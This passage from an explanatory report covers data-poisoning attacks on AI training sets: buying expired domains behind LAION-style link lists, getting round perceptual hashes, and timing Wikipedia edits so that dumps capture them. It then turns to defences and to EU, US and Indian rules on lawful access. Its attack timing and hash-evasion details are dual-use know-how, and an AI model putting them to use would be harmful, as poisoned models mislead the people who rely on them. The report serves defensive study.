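The lost images also affect research. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that researchers who download LAION at different times probably train on different subsets, which makes their experiments nearly impossible to reproduce. Checking hashes keeps changed images out of training, but each team still gets only the images that are online and unchanged when it downloads them.

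A perceptual hash is a compromise that attackers can get around. It is meant to stay the same when someone compresses or slightly resizes a picture, and COYO-700M came with hashes of this kind. But it tolerates small changes by ignoring detail, so many different files share the same hash. An attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this. A small backdoor patch on an otherwise unchanged picture might need little or no adjustment.

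Perceptual hashes could still catch accidental changes. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* found images in Conceptual Captions that contained only the words "this image is no longer available", still paired with the captions of the photographs they had replaced. A perceptual hash would probably detect this accidental split view because nobody designed the replacement to match the original.

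Even an exact hash proves only that a file is the one the maintainer hashed. If the attacker bought the domain and replaced the picture before then, the poisoned picture gets a valid hash. Developers also have to trust the maintainer to give everyone the same list, and Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs as a safeguard.

### What has changed since 2023

Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the datasets now include SHA-256 cryptographic hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that sent about three-quarters of the download requests to their domains. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion images with a SHA-256 hash for each, and cites the work of Carlini and colleagues as the reason for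 the hashes. But three other large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of their paper, had no such hashes.

Hashes help only if people check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, the two old face datasets, had cryptographic hashes when the research began. Neither came with an official downloading tool, so Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and the one for PubFig required the user to run a separate program.

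LAION later used the hashes it had computed in March 2023 to remove links to suspected child sexual abuse material. It withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 such links. Child-protection organisations supplied lists of hashes of known illegal images. LAION compared these with its own hashes and identified 2,236 suspect links without opening any of the pictures. In August 2024 it released the cleaned list of 5.5 billion links as Re-LAION-5B.

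LAION argues that the hashes also prevent new, unchecked images from entering a training set that someone builds from Re-LAION-5B. This is true only for developers who run the check. If LAION computed the hashes from a fresh download, a picture that someone replaced between the end of the original collection in 2022 and March 2023 would pass the check. Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, so all of its addresses date from 2022 or earlier, and more of their domains will expire each year.

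More recent studies have measured how many links still work, but not how many domains are for sale. Their results for DataComp's links show a gradual decline:

- In 2024, the team behind *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* could download fewer than 90% of the images.
- In April 2025, Hong and colleagues tried a random sample of 12.8 million links, and 21.4% failed. All of them had worked when DataComp's creators collected the images, about two years earlier.
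- In April 2026, 76.1% of 372 million links returned a file, according to *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026).

The samples and tools differed, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

An attacker also can't necessarily buy the domain behind a dead link. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 1.2 million of the 2.7 million failures were on websites that still returned other images. The remaining 1.5 million were on sites where every download failed, but some of those sites still had owners, including the largest, which now shows a login page. In 19% of the failures the server refused access, and some of those pictures still opened in an ordinary browser, which suggests that the site was blocking the downloading tool. Another common error usually means that the domain name no longer exists, and an attacker would look for those cases. Nobody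 in these studies checked whether the domain names were available or what they cost, so the 2022 survey remains the best measurement of what an attacker could buy.

Text datasets can have the same weakness if users have to fetch the documents themselves. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 122 million documents from German university websites and released an index of them with a tool for retrieving the originals. The crawls behind the index date from 2012 to 2025, so a page may have changed by the time a developer fetches it from its old address.

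Some downloading tools make up for dead links without adding security. The tool in *Theia* tries another link whenever one fails, until it has enough images. It also checks that each file is complete, which catches broken downloads and error pages but would not catch a complete image from an attacker's server.

It is hard to say how many current models these lists could affect. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp lists from the hosting site Hugging Face, including half a million in October 2024 alone, but people who download a list may not fetch its images or train on them. Researchers were still building new datasets from Re-LAION-5B in 2025. As *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* notes, the companies behind newer image generators have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those companies use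 LAION's links or check the hashes.

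## How can an attacker time an edit so that a snapshot captures it?

An attacker has to predict when the snapshot software will reach a page, and then edit the page shortly before. In 2022 this was easy to predict for Wikipedia, because its dumps (downloadable copies of the whole encyclopedia) started at known times and went through the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English edition could have ended up in a dump, even though volunteers revert most vandalism quickly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since rebuilt part of the dump system, mainly to make it faster and more reliable.

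Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape its live pages and offers the dumps instead. Developers generally comply. BERT's creators, who took over 75% of that early language model's training words from English Wikipedia, advise others to download the latest dump. Developers who follow the rules therefore get a copy made at a time that outsiders can predict.

Frontrunning requires much less control than buying an expired domain. Someone might enter the wrong figure for the state's area in the article on Texas, and a volunteer might correct it ten minutes later. If the software copied the article between those two edits, the error stays in the dump.

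### Predicting when an article will be copied

At the time of the study, Wikimedia made a dump of English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its own block of articles in order of page number. This took nearly a day, so a dump had no single cut-off time. It could include an evening edit to one article and miss a morning edit to another.

An attacker therefore needs a separate prediction for each article. Wikimedia publishes live statistics on each dump, which show when it started, and the copying speed changes little from one dump to the next. Carlini and colleagues combined these facts in a simple estimate:

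predicted time = *t*₀ + (*t*ᵢ,prev − *t*₀,prev)

Here *t*₀ is the start of the current dump, *t*₀,prev is the start of the previous dump, and *t*ᵢ,prev is when the previous dump reached article *i*. If the software reached the Texas article nine hours into the previous dump, it will probably reach it about nine hours into this one.

Wikimedia does not publish *t*ᵢ,prev, but the researchers worked it out from the public edit history. The software must have copied an article after the last edit that appears in the dump and before the first edit that doesn't. For a single article those two edits are often days apart, but each program copies its articles in sequence, so edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range. The researchers fitted a straight line through the ranges for each program's articles, and the line was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting it onto the next dump added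 an error of up to about 30 minutes in most cases. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copying.

### How long malicious edits last

The researchers made no malicious edits because they considered that unethical. They collected every edit to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by searching for phrases editors often use when they undo a change. They then measured the time between each reversion and the edit just before it.

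About half of the reversions came within five minutes, but roughly 35% took more than 30 minutes, 32% more than an hour, and around 10% more than a day. These slow cases raise the average to 2.5 hours. The method probably understates how long vandalism lasts, since the bad edit was sometimes earlier than the researchers assumed. It also leaves out malicious edits that nobody reverted.

### The chance of success

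An attacker who edits too early gives volunteers time to revert the change, and one who edits too late misses the dump. Carlini and colleagues calculated, for each article, the chance that an edit avoids both failures, and averaged it over all articles:

*A*(*a*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σᵢ [1 − *p*(reverted between *t̂*ᵢ + *a* and *t*ᵢ,high)] × [1 − *late*ᵢ]

*D* is the set of articles, and *t̂*ᵢ is the predicted copying time for article *i*. The attacker shifts every edit by the same amount, *a*, partly because dumps tend to speed up slightly. The true copying time lies between *t*ᵢ,low and *t*ᵢ,high. The term *late*ᵢ is 1 if the edit comes after *t*ᵢ,low, and 0 otherwise.

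The formula assumes the worst case for the attacker at both ends of the period when the software might copy an article. Suppose that period is 8:50 to 9:30 for the Texas article. An edit at 8:40 counts as a success only if it survives until 9:30, and about a third of reverted edits last that long. An edit at 9:00 counts as a failure, even though the software might not reach the article until 9:15.

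The researchers tried different values of *a*, and the best gave a success rate of 6.5%. This is a lower bound, and their reversion data suggest that the true rate is higher. If 10% of reverted edits last more than a day, an attacker who edited each article a full day before the snapshot captured it should get about 10% of the edits into the dump without precise timing.

In practice, though, nobody could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The calculation assumes one malicious edit to every article, which means millions of edits in about a day. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals' IP addresses, and the formula accounts for neither. The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a snapshot captures any one well-timed edit.

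This affects how much poison an attacker could plausibly plant. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the training data. To reach that share of the first OLMo models' data through Wikipedia alone, an attacker would have to alter about 2.3% of the encyclopedia's text. At a 6.5% success rate, that means editing more than a third of all articles, which the limits and bans would almost certainly prevent. Souly and colleagues needed 250 poisoned documents for their gibberish backdoor. Getting that many poisoned pages into a dump would take about 3,800 edits at the same rate. That is still a lot of vandalism, and several hundred random tokens in the middle of an article would be easy to spot.

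Some attacks need only one edit, and the attacker can try again on the same article if a volunteer reverts the first attempt. Carlini and colleagues give the example of someone asking a database built from Wikipedia, "which politicians were gang members?" A small edit at the right time could add an innocent person to the answer. Such databases may update even less often than the dumps, so the error could last for months.

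### Other languages

The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. Estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between dumps, so their copying times are easier to predict. Some larger editions, such as Spanish and Italian, had rates close to the English figure.

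Editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, have low estimates but may be no safer than the others. The researchers could narrow down the copying time for these editions only to a wide range, and their formula then gives a very low lower bound.

Models for these languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained only on the 104 largest language editions. Rate limits and bans also apply to these editions, so an attacker is unlikely to poison a quarter of one.

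### Two ways to protect a dump

Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order. An attacker would then know the day of the dump but not when any particular article would be copied, and would have to keep a malicious edit in place throughout the dump. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if copying takes 24 hours and review takes an average of 2.5 hours, the share of articles protected is 1 − 2.5/24, or about 89.5%. The remaining 10.5% is an average, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.5% estimated for the existing system, which is a deliberately low floor. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reverted edits that last more than an hour, since an attacker who can predict the copying time needs an edit to last about that long.

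The other defence is to hold each dump back for review. Wikimedia would copy an article, wait a day, apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime, and then release the dump. Extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits reverted in time from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia could apply only trusted editors' changes, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text.

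The random order is less effective against an attacker with many accounts, who can restore a malicious edit each time a volunteer removes it, keeping it in place for more of the day. The hold should work better against this, since it would ignore changes that untrusted accounts make after the copying. Neither defence works well on quiet articles or in languages with few moderators, where a bad edit can easily last longer than a day.

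Subtle edits get past both defences, because both depend on someone noticing the problem. Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who makes small changes over a long period, each of which looks acceptable to a human reader but affects what a model learns. This attacker does not need to predict when the dump will happen, because the edits will still be there.

### Common Crawl

Common Crawl's archives are also snapshots, but they have no moderators to revert a bad page before or after the crawl. The owner of a website can post poisoned text and leave it up until the crawler arrives, so timing matters much less. In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over an expired domain that the crawler has visited before. The attacker can also link from that domain to new pages, which the crawler may then follow. The researchers did not carry out this attack.

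However, the crawler might not visit. It seems to give lower priority to domains that have failed to respond in several crawls. One of the domains the researchers had bought accounted for more than 90% of the responses Common Crawl recorded for the whole group.

The archive is so large that poisoning a large part of it would be impractical. One megabyte of text would have been about 2.5 billionths of the autumn 2022 crawl, which was 380 tebibytes. The fraction would be nearly the same for the October 2026 archive, which Common Crawl puts at 371 tebibytes.

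But developers rarely train on a whole archive. They select parts of it, and poisoned text that passes the selection makes up a much larger share of what is left. In CC-100, a multilingual dataset made from Common Crawl, the same megabyte would be about 0.001% of the English text but 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. If the poisoned share affects whether a model picks up false beliefs, as it may, speakers of less common languages are much more exposed.

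### What Wikimedia has changed

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the attack and both defences before publishing, and researchers there acknowledged the weakness. Wikimedia has since changed the dump system considerably, but its engineers say they did so for stability, speed and reliability, and their public plans include neither random ordering nor a review period.

On 12 January 2026, Wikimedia decided to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones and to produce both only once a month, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator. The mid-month dump stopped that month. An attacker now has half as many dumps to target, but a captured edit stays in the latest dump for longer.

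The new files come from an internal table that holds the current version of every page. Wikimedia updates this table daily instead of going through the articles one by one for each dump, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) explains. The 2022 timing estimates therefore don't apply to these files. If each update records all pages at about the same moment, timing an edit could be easier, because an attacker would need to predict only one time for the whole encyclopedia.

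The new process may also delay publication. The original plan in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* (2023) allowed up to two days before the files came out. A delay protects users only if the software applies the reversions that editors make during it, and the plan does not provide for this. According to a 2024 status note on Wikimedia Phabricator, the system checks for revisions that are missing or don't match Wikipedia's database. A vandal's edit would pass this check because it is a real revision in that database.

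Part of the old process also survives. Wikimedia's engineers said in January 2026 that they would keep producing the older file of current articles, although by August the download page was directing users to the new files. Logs from September 2025 show that the older file still consisted of blocks of consecutive page numbers. The original attack might therefore still work on it, but Wikimedia moved the old programs to new infrastructure in July 2025, which may have changed their timing.

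Those logs come from an investigation of a faulty dump. OloffTheMeta (2025) reported in *20250901 enwiki dump is triple the normal size* that one version of the September 2025 English dump was about three times as large as it should have been. An engineer suspected that a program had crashed and restarted several times, adding the same data to the file on each run. The published checksums (hashes of the files) were also faulty, so users could not rely on them to detect the damage.

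Developers can also get Wikipedia's text from Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, which offers regular snapshots, single articles on request and a live stream of changes. The snapshots have the same basic weakness as the dumps. Wikimedia also planned a fixed schedule for the earlier free HTML dumps, around the 2nd and 21st of each month.

A developer could use the live stream to apply the one-day hold that Carlini and colleagues proposed, keeping each new edit out of the training data for a day and dropping it if an experienced editor reverts it. Wikimedia Enterprise has also added "credibility signals" to its data, which might help a developer decide which edits to hold for longer. This takes more work than downloading a finished dataset. Wikimedia Enterprise publishes one for machine learning, made up of English and French articles, on the data-sharing site Kaggle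 and updated it in May 2026. Any malicious edit in the snapshot it was made from would reach everyone who downloads that version.

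## What do legal rules count as lawfully accessed, licensed or user-uploaded data?

Legal rules on training data mostly concern how a developer obtained a copy and whether the rights holder agreed or objected. In the EU, a developer may generally train on any work it can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. American judges have distinguished bought books from pirated ones, though they disagree about how much the difference matters. For posts on social networks, developers rely on the platform's terms and on data-protection law. Some of these rules also produce records of where data came from, but the rules rarely require anyone to check whether a file has been tampered with or contains deceptive content.

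### The EU exception for text and data mining

Training involves copying. A crawler copies the hobbyist's page about US states, and the developer copies it again while cleaning and storing the data. Authors in the EU can normally forbid such copies, but Article 4 of the EU's copyright directive, Directive 2019/790, allows copying for text and data mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique" for extracting information such as patterns and trends from digital text and data. Both companies and researchers can use the exception, and they may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires.

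The developer must have lawful access to the work, and the rights holder must not have reserved the right to mine it. The directive's recitals (explanatory notes that precede its articles) describe lawful access as including access through subscriptions or open-access policies, and access to anything freely available online. The hobbyist's page is lawfully accessible because anyone can open it. A newspaper article behind a paywall is lawfully accessible to a developer with a suitable subscription, but not to one that gets around the paywall.

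A rights reservation, or opt-out, is an express statement that others may not mine the work. The directive gives machine-readable statements as an example of a suitable form for material published online. The most common is robots.txt, which is attached to the website rather than the work. If another site republishes the hobbyist's map, the hobbyist can't edit that site's robots.txt, so a crawler that finds the map there won't encounter the hobbyist's opt-out.

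In a case against LAION, German courts have considered which statements count as a machine-readable opt-out. *EU AI Act*, law firm Clifford Chance's guide to the newer EU duties, describes the Hamburg Regional Court's decision as the only one in the EU at the time that directly addressed how the exception applies. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued because LAION downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency whose terms barred automated programs. In 2024 the court ruled for LAION under a separate exception for scientific research, and suggested in passing that a reservation in ordinary language might be machine-readable. A higher court upheld the result in December 2025, but found that the agency's terms were not machine-readable with the technology of 2021. Whether a sentence on a website works as an opt-out may therefore depend on what crawlers could process when they visited.

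### *Like Company v Google*

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice concerns a freely accessible news site. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the site's Hungarian publisher, Like Company, ran an article in July 2023 about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article, the answer described a pool 25 metres long that the article did not mention. Like Company sued, alleging that Google had used its articles both to train Gemini and to answer users' questions.

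A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. One, as translated in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (2025), was whether the "reproduction of lawfully accessible works" in training falls within the mining exception. That wording presupposes lawful access, so the Court could answer without defining lawful access. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) argued that the questions confuse the training of a model with a chatbot's display of articles, and urged the Court to be cautious.

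An advocate general is an independent adviser within the Court who proposes an answer before the judges deliberate. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges on 3 November to concentrate on the chatbot's answers, but he also discussed training. He considered the training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, for two reasons summarised in a press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). First, nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. Second, the publisher had relied on a right that covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training.

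The opinion nonetheless concludes that the mining exception generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, under the opinion's interpretation of lawful access, developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as piracy sites and shadow libraries (large online collections of pirated books and papers), or bypass technical protection. Many sources seem to fall between the obviously illegal and the clearly lawful. A developer can recognise a famous shadow library, but probably can't tell that a blog has copied the hobbyist's map without permission. The opinion gives developers little reason to find out who owned each ordinary-looking page.

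According to Cornelißen, Szpunar's opinion accepts robots.txt as an opt-out, as well as Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets a site refuse AI training by Google and remain in its search results. Even a reservation in a website's terms could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Cornelißen also reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a shared robots.txt signal against AI training. The signal does not cover chatbots that fetch pages live to answer a question.

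For those live answers, access is one of two factors in the opinion. A chatbot may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall or another technical barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that users no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Rijo notes that the Advocate General rejected Google's argument that publishers of freely accessible articles implicitly agree to this reuse. The Advocate General nevertheless thought that the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. A ruling against Google could force it to pay for such content, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

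The opinion does not bind the Court, and Szpunar warned that some of its views on hypothetical matters are provisional. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, their judgment may leave open whether the exception covers training. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion's economic assumptions, counting 34 premises about the market, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, and Schrepel objects that no competition authority has found this. The premise matters because an opt-out is worth much less to a publisher that cannot negotiate a price.

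### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The mining exception governs what developers may copy but doesn't require them to disclose what they copied. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, adds two duties for companies that offer general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs, and Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the training content. According to Clifford Chance, both duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and apply wherever the company trained the model.

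A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can show that it meets the first duty. In Measure 1.2 of the copyright chapter, signatories commit to collecting only lawfully accessible content when they crawl the web. They also commit not to bypass effective technical barriers such as paywalls, and to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. An EU website is to link to the official lists of these sites.

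These checks rely on a website's known status, so they miss a new piracy site until a court or authority acts. Under the commitment on paywalls, it is also unclear whether a crawler circumvents a paywall if it passes through without detecting it, as Common Crawl's can with some JavaScript paywalls.

Under Measure 1.3, which covers opt-outs, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals, including metadata attached to a file. These other signals must either come from a recognised standards body or be technically workable, widely used by rights holders and generally agreed in EU-level discussions. A photographer who invents a private opt-out label for a picture therefore can't count on a signatory's crawler to recognise it.

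Following the Code does not guarantee that a company complies with copyright law. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* gave an example from the March 2025 draft, which asked for "best efforts" to respect signals other than robots.txt. Under the directive, a developer can't rely on the exception if the rights holder has validly opted out, however hard it tried to find the opt-out. The final Code dropped the phrase "best efforts" but still states that courts decide what copyright law requires.

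### Datasets that someone else collected

Many developers train on data that other organisations gathered. The second draft of the Code would have committed signatories to making reasonable efforts to assess whether third-party datasets complied with copyright law, carrying out due diligence before signing a contract for data, and seeking assurances from the suppliers of private datasets. According to Slaughter and May, the third draft reduced this to reasonable efforts to obtain "adequate information" about whether the supplier's crawlers had followed robots.txt.

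The final text does not commit signatories to checking third-party datasets. It has only a sentence in Measure 1.3 stating that the commitment does not affect how copyright law applies to content that third parties scraped and signatories then used. A signatory may still be liable for infringing material in a purchased dataset. The commitment on piracy sites became firmer between the third draft and the final Code. The draft required reasonable efforts to avoid these sites, while the final Code requires signatories to exclude them, though only those that courts or authorities have recognised.

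This could leave out a great deal of training data. If a signatory built a model mostly from Common Crawl's archives, as Olmo 3's developers did, it would not have crawled those pages itself, and Common Crawl would not have crawled them on its behalf. Measures 1.2 and 1.3 would therefore probably not apply to three-quarters of the data. They might apply to a link-list dataset such as LAION's, because the developer's own tool downloads the pictures, but that depends on whether fetching a list of addresses counts as crawling.

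The Code also leaves out data that developers obtain without a crawler. Open Future's *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI?* (2025) pointed out that the third draft would not have covered Meta's use of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to download large collections that included pirated books. It argued that the limit to web crawling had no basis in Article 53(1)(c), which requires a policy on copyright law however a company acquires the works. The final version kept the limit, so a signatory's promise to avoid piracy sites still applies only when it crawls the web.

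### What the public summary reveals

The European Commission published the template for the public summary on 24 July 2025, and unlike the Code, it is mandatory. The first of its three parts covers general information about the company, the model, and the types and approximate amounts of data. In the second, the company lists its sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped web data, user data, synthetic data (made by other models) and anything else. The third covers how the company respected opt-outs and avoided or removed illegal content.

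For scraped data, the company describes what it collected and lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Small companies have a lighter requirement. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, but generally not pages that a finished chatbot fetches to answer a question. The EU's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

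The summary gives only a rough record of where the data came from. If a developer scraped a million domains, the summary would list 100,000 of them and would almost certainly omit the hobbyist's site, which has only a few pages. For a large site on the list, readers would learn the domain name but not which pages the developer took or what they contained that day. Naming a dataset of links reveals even less about the data's integrity, since two developers who used the same links may have downloaded different images.

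Clifford Chance explains that companies must describe public datasets in more detail than licensed or other private ones. This difference is meant to protect trade secrets, but it gives outsiders less information about the datasets they can't inspect themselves.

This limits what rights holders can do with the summaries. According to Cornelißen, the Advocate General in *Like Company* pointed to the summaries when discussing how publishers could check that developers had respected their opt-outs. A large newspaper might find its domain on a list and question the developer, but a small publisher in the other 90% could not tell from the summary whether its work had been used. Like Company itself had no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on its articles, and a summary that omitted its domains would not have provided any. The Code gives rights holders a contact point for complaints, but they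 need enough information to make a specific complaint.

### Bought and pirated books in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for text and data mining. Developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts apply case by case by weighing four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original work. Lawful access is not a formal condition of fair use, so courts have had to decide whether training on stolen copies matters.

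In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned the pages, and it had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books and scanning the purchased ones were both fair use, but that downloading the pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent central library was not. He required Anthropic to justify acquiring the copies separately from training on them.

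Anthropic settled the dispute over the pirated library by agreeing to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about half a million books, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval in September 2025. The sum gives other developers a strong financial reason to keep proof of purchase, but a settlement sets no legal precedent.

Judge Vince Chhabria took a different view of piracy in *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after Alsup's ruling in the same federal district court. Meta had downloaded books from shadow libraries and used them to train its Llama models. Chhabria considered the downloading together with its eventual purpose, so the books' source did not settle whether the use was fair. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued presented too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. Chhabria stressed that the ruling applied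 only to those authors, and he expected that others with better evidence would often win. A separate claim, that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, remained open.

The two judges disagreed about how much the source of a copy matters, but neither case concerned the authenticity of the text. A scan of a purchased novel and a file from a shadow library may contain the same words, but only the scan would have been safe under Alsup's ruling. A printed book gives the developer better evidence of origin, because it comes from a known publisher and the purchase leaves a record. A shadow-library file has been handled by people the developer can't identify, and someone may have altered it. That would be a practical reason to prefer bought copies, separate from the legal one.

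### India's proposed licence

In December 2025, a committee appointed by India's industry department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training and invited public comments. The licence would let developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse. In return, companies would pay royalties based on their revenue to a central body, which would distribute the money to rights holders. The plan would require a change to India's Copyright Act. Nasscom, the country's technology industry association, dissented and preferred a data-mining exception that lets rights holders opt out.

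Lawful access would matter more under this plan than in the EU, because rightsholders could not opt out. The licence would not allow a developer to bypass a paywall, but a developer with lawful access would need no further permission. One payment could then cover a whole dataset without anyone having to identify the author of each item.

### Posts that users upload

A social network that wants to train a model on content its users upload has to deal with both copyright and privacy. For copyright, it relies on its terms of service. A user who uploads a photograph typically grants the platform a broad licence to copy and use it, and confirms that they have the right to grant that licence. Platforms rarely verify this. If the user took the photograph from someone else's website, the licence can't bind the copyright owner.

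Regardless of the terms, a company needs a legal basis for using information about identifiable people under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. One basis is consent. Another is "legitimate interests", which applies if the company has a lawful aim, the company needs the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. A company relying on this second basis doesn't have to ask each person first, but people have a right to object.

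Meta announced that from 27 May 2025 it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. It found that Meta had a legitimate aim and could not achieve it equally well by less intrusive means. It also considered that users could object or make their posts private. The court rejected the argument that Meta was violating the EU's Digital Markets Act by combining personal data from different services.

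The Cologne ruling is weaker authority than a full judgment because the court made only a summary assessment in an urgent procedure. The safeguards also protect account holders, who can hide their own posts, better than people who appear in a friend's public photograph and may not know it exists. Other companies that scrape the same posts could not rely on Meta's terms or settings, so they would need to justify the use on other grounds.

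Data-protection law comes closer than copyright to addressing the integrity and honesty of data. The GDPR requires companies to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and to protect it against unauthorised changes. But its accuracy rule covers only facts about identifiable people. A user who posts a thousand times that California is larger in area than Texas would not breach it, and Meta would have the same legal basis for training on those public posts as on correct ones.

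### The rules compared

The table leaves out dedicated security rules, such as Article 15 of the AI Act, which mentions data poisoning but applies to high-risk systems.

| Rule | What it tests | Does it test for alteration or malicious content? |
|---|---|---|
| EU mining exception (Article 4) | Lawful access, and whether the rights holder has opted out | No |
| AI Act copyright policy and Code of Practice | Whether the company has a policy; for signatories' web crawling, respect for paywalls, robots.txt and lists of piracy sites | No |
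| AI Act public summary | Whether the company has disclosed its main sources and described its data processing | No, though it must describe how it avoided or removed illegal content |
| US fair use (*Bartz* and *Kadrey*) | Purpose and market effect of the copying; in *Bartz*, also how the company acquired its copies | No |
| India's proposed licence | Lawful access and payment of royalties | No |
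| Platform terms | Whether the user granted a licence | No |
| GDPR | Legal basis for using personal data, and handling of objections | Partly: accuracy of personal data and protection against unauthorised changes |

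## Do lawful-access rules make training data easier or harder to poison?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly by trying to poison models trained on data collected with and without such rules. Researchers have measured how unevenly sites opt out and how often sites show crawlers a different page, but the expected effects of published source lists, changing datasets and contracts are mostly inferred. On this evidence, the rules probably make false claims a little easier to spread on subjects where many honest publishers opt out, and make the sources a developer licenses harder to tamper with. They do little to stop a backdoor that needs only a few hundred documents, since an attacker can still put those on the open web.

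### Reputable sites opt out more often

Opt-outs became common within about a year. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets made from Common Crawl. In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully barred at least one of the crawlers the study tracked from about 1% of the datasets' tokens. By April 2024 the figure was 5% to 7%. It rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% among the largest sources, and from 3% to nearly 45% among the news sites in that group.

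Later counts show that blocking is still concentrated in news. Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) reported that 79% of almost 100 top British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that only 10.6% of the million most visited websites disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot in September 2025. The think tank Bruegel put opt-outs much higher, at 25% to 30% of all online content, in *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025). That estimate is close to what Longpre and colleagues found for the largest sources, but far above their figure for whole datasets.

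*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the growth of these restrictions slowed after an initial surge. New default settings could speed it up again. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects many other organisations' websites, announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026 it would by default block training crawlers on pages with ads for all new domains. A default like this stops training crawlers from collecting the pages of honest owners who never look at the setting, but an attacker who wants to be crawled can switch it off.

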